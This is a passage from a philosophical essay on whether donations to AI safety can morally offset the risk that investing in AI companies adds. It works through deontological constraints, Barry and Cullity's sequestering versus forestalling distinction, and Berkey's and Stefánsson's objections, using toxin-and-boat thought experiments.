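Nearly everyone agrees that people may drive to the supermarket, so a deontologist has to narrow the constraint. Mara might hope that the narrower version would not apply to her.

One way to narrow it is to ignore any harm whose probability is below some threshold. MacAskill and Mogensen reply by imagining someone about to press a button that might kill one person, with a probability just below the threshold. She then learns that the button might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. She clearly has to reconsider, and so does Mara, whose investment threatens everyone.

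Another way is to exclude harm that happens through other people's free choices. This would excuse the driver, Mara and the subscriber, but it would also excuse the arms trader, which is reason enough to reject it.

*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) reports David O'Brien's suggestion that the constraint should cover only harm people intend or use as a means. The driver intends no harm, but neither does Mara, nor does a company that releases a dangerous system for profit. The blog post accepts that merely foreseen harm can still make an act wrong if it outweighs the expected benefits. It also notes that most deontologists want a stronger constraint, because they think a rescuer may not run over one person on the way to saving five, even though she doesn't intend that death.

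*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* gives several replies of its own. One is that doing harm probably doesn't count for so much more than doing good that ordinary acts are wrong. Having a child also starts an endless series of harms and benefits, yet most deontologists think it is permissible. This reply would help Mara only if AI's benefits were large enough to outweigh the deaths she risks causing.

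The post also describes Eric, who is driving to rob a bank when another driver cuts him off and delays him by a few minutes. This changes the robbery slightly, but the other driver hasn't harmed the people in the bank. The same reasoning is a good defence of the trip to the supermarket, which changes how future harms happen without making them more likely. It would excuse Mara only if a similar catastrophe were just as likely without her.

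Unruh's reply to the paralysis argument is the most useful here because it explains how the driver's act differs from Mara's. Unruh bases the reply on ex ante risk, first in a doctoral thesis and later in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). In one case from the thesis, Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, from which it is likely to fall onto the traffic. In a second case, a rock is already there, and Ann replaces it with another that is just as likely to fall. If the new rock falls and kills a driver, she has done harm in both cases, but only in the first did she put anyone in more danger. Unruh argues that the reason against doing harm is much weaker in the second case.

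Driving to the supermarket is like replacing the rock, because it is as likely to prevent any given future person's early death as to cause it. Mara's investment, taken by itself, is like putting the first rock on the bridge, so the reply excuses the driver but not Mara. If someone else were certain to take her place, she would be more like Ann in the second case. On Unruh's view she would then bear little blame, though the arms trader might use the same defence.

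Unruh's account of harm also covers people who don't exist yet. On this account, people are in a harmed condition if they suffer or lose well-being. If an engineered disease leaves a girl born in 2060 in constant pain, she is harmed even if her parents would never have met without the AI boom. Extinction would harm the people alive at the time, but not people who are never born.

Unruh also considers acts that raise a risk and lower it again. A town buys an extra ambulance, which makes ambulance accidents more likely, and trains its drivers, which makes them less likely. If nobody's risk of any harm goes up overall, the constraint gives the town no reason not to buy the ambulance. But a company still has a reason not to sell a product that raises the risk of one cancer and lowers the risk of another, even if its customers are no less healthy on average. Like Deigan, Unruh would therefore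 require Mara's gift to lower the chance of the same harm her investment made more likely.

### Whose risk a gift could cancel

The doing/allowing distinction is a serious obstacle for an AI company that wants to cancel its risk. If its system goes wrong and kills people, the company has done harm, and preventing as many deaths elsewhere would not make up for that. The company could still remove the danger from its own system before anyone died, which would be like catching the brick. Engineers who do central work on the system face the same obstacle, even if each has only a small share in it. It is less clear whether the company or its engineers do harm when a terrorist misuses the system, especially if they took care to prevent misuse.

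The distinction between doing and allowing harm probably doesn't prevent an ordinary subscriber from using donations to offset the risk she adds. She makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, but she doesn't take part in building or releasing the system that would cause it. She may still have a duty not to add to the risk, and a donation that cancelled her contribution in time could satisfy that duty.

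Investors vary more. One who founds a company, sits on its board and presses for an early release resembles the engineers, while someone who owns a few AI shares through a pension fund resembles the subscriber. Mara buys new shares but has no say in how the company uses her money. She is probably more like the subscriber, though anyone who thinks the arms trader does harm has some reason to think she does too.

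## Whether a safety donation takes back one's own risk or reduces other people's

Even if Mara has only made a catastrophe more likely, her gift still has to cancel the risk she added. It could do this by removing existing risk or by stopping someone else from adding more. Barry and Cullity (2021) argue that whether an offset is legitimate can depend on its form. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that they have correctly distinguished legitimate offsets from illegitimate ones.

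Barry and Cullity distinguish *sequestering*, which removes danger, from *forestalling*, which stops other people from adding it. An airline passenger sequesters if she pays for trees to offset her flight, and forestalls if she buys cleaner cooking stoves for households that would otherwise have kept using dirtier ones. Both may leave the same amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but Barry and Cullity think that only the trees can make her flight permissible.

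### Boats on a river

They argue from cases about motorboats, which Berkey restates with exact amounts. One boat trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of the toxin.

- *Boating and Extracting.* Meg goes boating and runs a machine that takes 100 units of toxin out of the river.
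- *Business Opportunity.* The town has paid Meg to extract 100 units. She does so, then goes boating and puts 100 units back.
- *Boating and Buying Off.* Meg's neighbour Ned is about to go boating. She pays him to stay at home and goes boating herself.
- *Two Rivers.* Greg goes boating on this river and extracts 100 units from another one, which flows past a different town.

In each of Meg's cases, the river ends up with as much toxin as if she had done nothing, but Barry and Cullity permit only Boating and Extracting. They compare the risk people face after a set of acts with four baselines, and the acts must not add too much risk to any group relative to any baseline.

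The standard baseline is the risk people would face if the agent did none of the acts. The moralized baseline is the risk they would face if she did only what she already had a duty to do to reduce their risk. The attributional baseline is the risk they would face if she did none of the acts and the person she stopped didn't impose his risk either. The combined baseline makes both adjustments.

| Case | Units at the end | Standard | Moralized | Attributional | Combined | Permissible? |
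|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boating and Extracting | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Business Opportunity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 | No |
| Boating and Buying Off | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| Two Rivers (Greg's boating river) | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |

Greg fails even the standard baseline, because the people on the river he boats on get nothing from the extraction elsewhere. In Business Opportunity, the town was entitled to a river with 900 units in it, and Meg leaves 1,000. In Boating and Buying Off, the standard baseline is 1,100 units because Ned would have released his toxin if Meg had done nothing. Meg has added 100 units only if we also leave out Ned's trip.

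The combined baseline matters when a case has both problems. Suppose the town has paid Meg to extract 50 units, and Ned is planning a short trip that would release 50. Meg does the extraction, pays Ned to stay at home and releases 100 units herself, which leaves 1,050. The moralized and attributional baselines are both 1,000, so on either one she has added only 50 units. The combined baseline is 950, so on that one she has added the full 100.

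Barry and Cullity rely mainly on intuition for the attributional baseline. One possible explanation of that intuition is that the people downstream were already entitled to be safe from Ned. If Meg goes boating in his place, she uses up safety they were entitled to.

Hill, in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, thinks even Boating and Extracting is wrong. Hill imagines a gun that can also dissolve bullets other people have fired. Someone fires it recklessly into a crowd to see how it works, and for each person she kills, she saves another from somebody else's bullet. Hill argues that the shooter's acts pass the same baselines as Meg's, because she hasn't stopped anyone from firing, but that they are plainly wrong.

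A referee objected that we know whom the shooter killed, whereas Meg's toxin mixes with everyone else's. Hill answers that the shooting would be no better if all the bullets merged in the air and separated again before they landed. That seems right, but it shows only that the shooting can be wrong even if we can't trace the bullets. The shooter is still killing people, and Byrne would condemn her for that regardless of her effect on the total risk. Mara probably isn't killing anyone, so her case may still be like Meg's.

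### Three ways to spend $100

Berkey agrees that Meg may not simply take Ned's place. If nobody had a machine to extract the toxin, it would be wrong for anyone to go boating, and Meg would be using Ned's bad intentions to excuse a trip that benefits only her. But if Meg could pay $100 to extract her toxin, she could permissibly go boating whatever Ned was planning. Berkey thinks that paying Ned the same $100 to stay at home would then be much less objectionable, and perhaps not wrong.

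Now suppose Ned would accept $50. The river contains 1,000 units, and Meg has three options.

| What Meg does | Cost | Ned adds | Meg adds | Meg extracts | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts 100 units | $100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Pays Ned to stay at home | $50 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Pays Ned and extracts 50 units | $100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 1,050 |

The people downstream should want Meg to pay Ned and also extract 50 units, since this results in 0.5 fewer expected deaths among them than either alternative. But Barry and Cullity's theory forbids it. The attributional baseline without Ned's trip is 1,000 units, so Meg has added 50. If she only extracts, she hasn't stopped Ned from doing anything, so his 100 units count toward the baseline. The baseline is then 1,100, and the theory permits what she does. Berkey argues that no theory should permit the more dangerous option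 and forbid the safer one when both cost Meg the same.

Berkey proposes instead that one must spend at least what it would cost to sequester all of one's risk. Meg would have to spend at least $100, divided between extraction and buying people off in whatever way leaves the least risk. She couldn't pay Ned $50 and keep the other $50, because one person's wrongful intentions shouldn't make it cheaper for somebody else to impose a risk.

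Berkey also argues that if it is wrong to emit for luxury without offsetting, people who offset should pay what sequestering carbon would cost if everyone did it. Offsets are cheap partly because most people who ought to buy them don't, which leaves the cheapest projects to the few who do. The same reasoning would raise the price for Mara. Suppose she can cancel the risk from each dollar she invests for five cents today, but it would cost 50 cents if every investor in AI were trying to do the same. On Berkey's view she owes 50 cents per dollar, assuming AI risk can be sequestered at all.

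### Four kinds of safety donation

The machine in Boating and Extracting can remove any 100 units of toxin already in the river, even if they didn't come from Meg's own boat. A donation could therefore sequester AI risk by making another company's system safer, if that system is already in use. But most of the feared danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet, and it is hard to say whether that danger is comparable to toxin already in the river.

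| What Mara's gift pays for | The nearest thing on the river | Kind of offset |
|---|---|---|
| A fix for the system her investment paid for | Extracting toxin, or fitting a filter to her own boat | Sequestering, or preventing her own risk |
| Alignment research that any company can use | Giving every boater a cleaner engine | Mostly forestalling |
| A campaign that delays a rival company | Paying Ned to stay at home | Forestalling |
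| Evaluation or oversight of the whole industry | Inspecting every boat, including her own | A mixture |

Mara has the strongest case for cancelling her own risk if her donation funds a fix for her own company's system. If people are already using the system, the fix resembles extracting the toxin. If the company hasn't released it yet, the fix is more like a filter that stops the toxin from reaching the water. But the company might have paid for the same fix itself, in which case Mara's gift only leaves it with more money for capabilities work. It might also respond to the fix by giving the system more power or selling it to more people.

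Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers want. Where it improves systems already in use, it removes existing danger. More often it will make other companies' future systems less dangerous than they would have been, just as the cleaner cooking stoves reduce future emissions. Barry and Cullity count the stoves as forestalling, so they should probably say the same about most of this research. Suppose a fifth of the risk it removes would have come from Mara's own company and the rest from rivals' future systems. Then only that fifth counts, and it cancels 1.66 of the 8.3 expected deaths she added, leaving 6.64.

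Delaying a rival is the clearest case of forestalling, but it is worse than paying Ned in two respects. Ned's trip never happens, whereas the rival may release the same system a year later, so the delay helps only if someone uses the year to make the system safer. Mara may also profit from the delay. If the rival's customers move to her company, the company will have more money to spend on capabilities, as if Ned's passengers had paid Meg to make extra trips.

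Whether evaluation counts as sequestering depends on what the evaluators find and what happens next. If they discover a flaw in a system people are using and the company repairs it, they have removed an existing danger. If they persuade a rival not to release a dangerous system, they have forestalled a new one. If they stop Mara's own company from releasing such a system, they have undone part of what her money did. Mara can't know in advance which of these will happen, so she would have to estimate how much of the benefit would come from each.

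### Where the comparison with toxin fails

A machine that extracts 100 units does so however polluted the river is, but the effect of safety work often depends on how much risk there already is. Suppose a safeguard halves the danger from every AI system. It removes one percentage point of risk if careful companies have kept the total chance of catastrophe down to 2 per cent, but five points if reckless companies have raised it to 10 per cent. In the second case, Mara could offset five times as much investment with the same gift just because other people were behaving worse, which is the kind of advantage Berkey's rule is supposed to prevent.

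Knowledge is also harder to remove than a toxin. If Mara's money helps engineers discover and publish a cheaper way to train powerful systems, nobody can make other people forget it. A donation can only pay for some protection against what people do with the discovery.

Mara adds to the danger partly by taking away time. Suppose her investment brings her company's next system forward by one minute. A campaign that delays every company by a minute seems to give back exactly the time she took, but it does so by stopping people from acting, which sounds like forestalling. She has replaced the missing time if we think of the danger as coming from a shortage of it, but if we think of the danger as coming from the systems, she has stopped other people from adding to it.

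Mara may not need to settle this. A delay to every company also delays hers, so her company's system arrives when it would have without her. She has then taken back her own contribution, and the delay to the other companies is an additional benefit. This should satisfy even the attributional baseline. A campaign against one rival doesn't give her this defence, because her own company's system still arrives a minute early.

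### If no donation counts as sequestering

A sceptic could say that no donation Mara could make resembles extraction. The dangerous systems don't exist yet, her company will decide what to fix, and she can't afford to buy a worldwide delay. Her money can only make other people's future work a little less dangerous. How much this objection matters depends on why one thought offsets might work.

People who accept netting think it makes no difference whether a donation takes back the donor's own risk or reduces other people's. Barry and Cullity's distinction concerns who would have added the risk. If only the total matters, preventing Ned from adding risk is as good as removing it after he has added it.

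Byrne would also let Annie offset by forestalling, since stealing one of the gunslinger's bullets prevents him from adding to Ben's danger. Barry and Cullity's theory seems to give the opposite verdict. If Annie had not been involved and the gunslinger had lacked that bullet, he would have had three bullets and eight chambers, so the attributional baseline is 3/8. After the swap and the theft, Ben's chance of dying is 3/6, so by this measure Annie has added 1/8. Both views could be right, since Byrne's concerns only whether Annie wronged Ben. But Mara would have to choose between them to know whether Rosa has a complaint.

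Deigan allows offsets that remove somebody else's weight from the scale, but is somewhat sceptical that preventing other people's emissions is enough. If that doubt is justified, Mara can't rely on Deigan's rule either.

On the strict view, most offsets were already wrong, and the exception for an agent who prevents her own act from doing harm no longer applies. Little changes for people who think Rosa has a right to a say, because their objection doesn't depend on who imposes the risk that the gift reduces.

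Barry and Cullity would have to say that Mara's gift can't make her investment permissible. Under Berkey's rule, too, forestalling alone can't make an act permissible when sequestering is impossible, which has a strange result. Suppose extraction is possible but costs $1 million for each boat trip, while other boaters will stay home for $50 each. Meg may then go boating if she spends $1 million paying 20,000 of them to stay home, since that reduces the risk far more than extraction would. But if the extractor breaks beyond repair, she is not permitted to go, even if she spends the $1 million the same way. The people downstream are equally safe in both cases, so it is hard to see why it should matter so much to them whether an unused extractor works.

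Berkey could reply that once nobody can extract the toxin, nobody may permissibly go boating, and Meg can't buy an exemption that depends on other people's misconduct. That reply is good when Meg would take one trip and pay to have another cancelled, but it seems weaker when she would prevent 20,000 expected deaths and cause one. A defender of AI offsets could reasonably agree with Berkey that Mara shouldn't benefit from other people's recklessness, without accepting that forestalling is worthless whenever sequestering is impossible.

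### Gifts that Mara already owed

Apart from forestalling, a gift might fail to count because the giver already owed it. In Business Opportunity, Meg does extract 100 units, but she can't set them against her boat trip because the town had already paid for them. The same reasoning applies to people whose job is to make AI safer. Neel Nanda argued that Ladish's work did far more good than his chatbot subscription did harm. If Ladish already had a duty to do that work because he had agreed to do it for a salary, the work belongs in the moralized baseline and can't also cancel the subscription's harm.

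Suppose Mara had promised, before she thought of investing, to give half of what she now gives to AI safety. Her whole gift prevents 8.3 expected deaths, so the half she owed prevents 4.15. Investing and giving the full amount adds no expected deaths compared with doing nothing, which is why she seemed to be cleared. But it adds 4.15 compared with the moralized baseline, in which she keeps her promise and doesn't invest.

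To bring her added risk back to zero, Mara has to prevent 12.45 expected deaths, which is the 4.15 she owed plus the 8.3 from her investment. If each extra dollar removes as much risk as the one before, her gift must be one and a half times as large as she thought. If she had owed the whole of it, she would have to give twice as much. (A duty to give that she has only because she invested doesn't count against her in this way, or else no offset could ever succeed.)

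How much of a donation counts as an offset is less clear when a wealthy person already owes money to good causes in general. Suppose Mara ought to give away $10,000 a year but may choose the cause, and she gives it all to AI safety when she could have spent it on malaria nets. Barry and Cullity define the moralized baseline by duties to reduce the risk to the same people. Nobody at risk from AI was entitled to Mara's $10,000, so on a literal reading of their definition she can count all of it.

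But then Mara would be counting the same $10,000 both as the gift she already owed to good causes and as an offset for her investment. She has given $10,000 less than she should have, even if, as a defender might say, nobody has a complaint because no particular person had a claim to the money. The moralized baseline is meant to prevent this double counting, so it seems best to extend it to any gift she would have owed without the investment.

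The extension matters most for the rich. Hill thinks that if Meg can remove toxin by pressing a switch, without giving anything up, she has to press it whether or not she goes boating. A billionaire who could give $1 million to AI safety without noticing the difference may be in a similar position. The more one thinks rich people owe, the less of a rich investor's gift can count as an offset. An investor who has already given everything she owed can count all of an additional gift as an offset.

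### Whether an offset changes who is harmed

Stefánsson objects that a carbon offset usually protects different people from those the emissions harm. This objection would apply even if the offset purely extracted carbon that nobody already had a duty to extract. It also applies to offsetting in advance. Stefánsson imagines a baby who offsets a lifetime's emissions and goes for a Sunday drive 20 years later. The drive could still cause a storm that kills somebody the offset did nothing to protect.

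Barry and Cullity reply by comparing Meg to another of her neighbours, Peg, who rows instead of using a motor. Peg adds no toxin, but her oars stir the water and so may change who swallows the toxin already in it. When Meg goes boating and extracts toxin, she may change who falls ill, but like Peg she leaves everyone's chance of falling ill the same.

They think Stefánsson's objection depends on an ambiguity. The claim that an offset makes it "more likely that some people will be harmed" could mean that there will probably be victims who would otherwise have escaped, which is true of both Meg and Peg. It could also mean that there are particular people whom the offsetter is more likely to harm than to help. That is true of Greg, who endangers one town and protects another, but not of Meg if she extracts enough toxin at the right time.

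Stefánsson argued that offsetting differs from harmless acts such as going for a walk because we can be more confident that emissions harm someone. Barry and Cullity answer with their example of shaking a bag before a ball is drawn from it to choose a victim. If the bag holds 100 balls, we can be 99 per cent confident that the shake changes who suffers, but it doesn't increase anyone's risk of being the victim. Stefánsson and Willners later criticised this example, and Barry and Cullity reply in *Another Shake of the Bag* that the criticism misunderstands the example's point.

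This answer depends on what Meg can reasonably be expected to know. Someone who knew where every drop of toxin would go could identify the people Meg was about to poison. Barry and Cullity accept this because they think recklessness depends on the evidence available to the agent. On their view, a man who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if an all-knowing observer could see that he would miss. Their argument therefore shows at most that Meg isn't reckless. It doesn't show that nobody will suffer because of her, and they don't claim that passing their test makes an offset morally unproblematic.

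For Mara, the dispute matters mainly in disasters smaller than extinction. In those cases, she is in Meg's position if she can't tell whom her investment will endanger and whom her gift will protect. If she can tell, she is in Greg's.

Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for carbon. Barry and Cullity admit that trees usually absorb carbon dioxide some time after a flight emits it, but they calculate that the delay does little harm. They start from John Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions take a total of six months from other people's lives, spread over more than 1,000 years. If offsets take effect a year late on average, about a thousandth of that harm remains, or four hours of life. For comparison, they calculate that 50 years of driving in the United States takes about 80 hours of life per driver from pedestrians under 20.

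The danger from Mara's investment may last a much shorter time. If it lasts ten years and her gift takes effect a year late, a tenth of the danger remains, which is 0.83 expected deaths. At 40 years of life per death, that is about 33 years of life lost, far too much to excuse as a side effect of everyday life.

Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, agrees with Stefánsson that doing more good can matter more than offsetting, even when an offset would protect the people put at risk. In one example, Jennifer drives for pleasure through a wealthy neighbourhood, and her car's fumes slightly raise the residents' risk of cancer. For $1,000 she could remove the same amount of gas from the air they breathe. She could instead clean the air in a poor neighbourhood where cancer rates are 25 times as high, or give the money to a malaria charity. Berkey thinks the residents have a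 weaker claim to the $1,000 because they have unfair advantages over most people even after Jennifer's drives, but that she still owes them an apology.

Berkey takes the drives as given and asks only how Jennifer should spend the money, but she could also decide not to drive. Barry and Cullity argue that people who could remove a serious risk can't in general justify imposing it by spending the money on a better cause. But they admit that someone who offsets must still explain why she didn't find a harmless way to enjoy herself and give away the money the offset would have cost. Hill makes a similar point with three buttons. The first gives you the pleasure of a martini, the second gives you the same pleasure but causes an expected cancer death next door, and the third prevents such a death. Hill thinks it is wrong to press the second and third when you could have pressed the first. If an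 ordinary fund would earn Mara nearly as much as her AI shares, she has a harmless alternative too.
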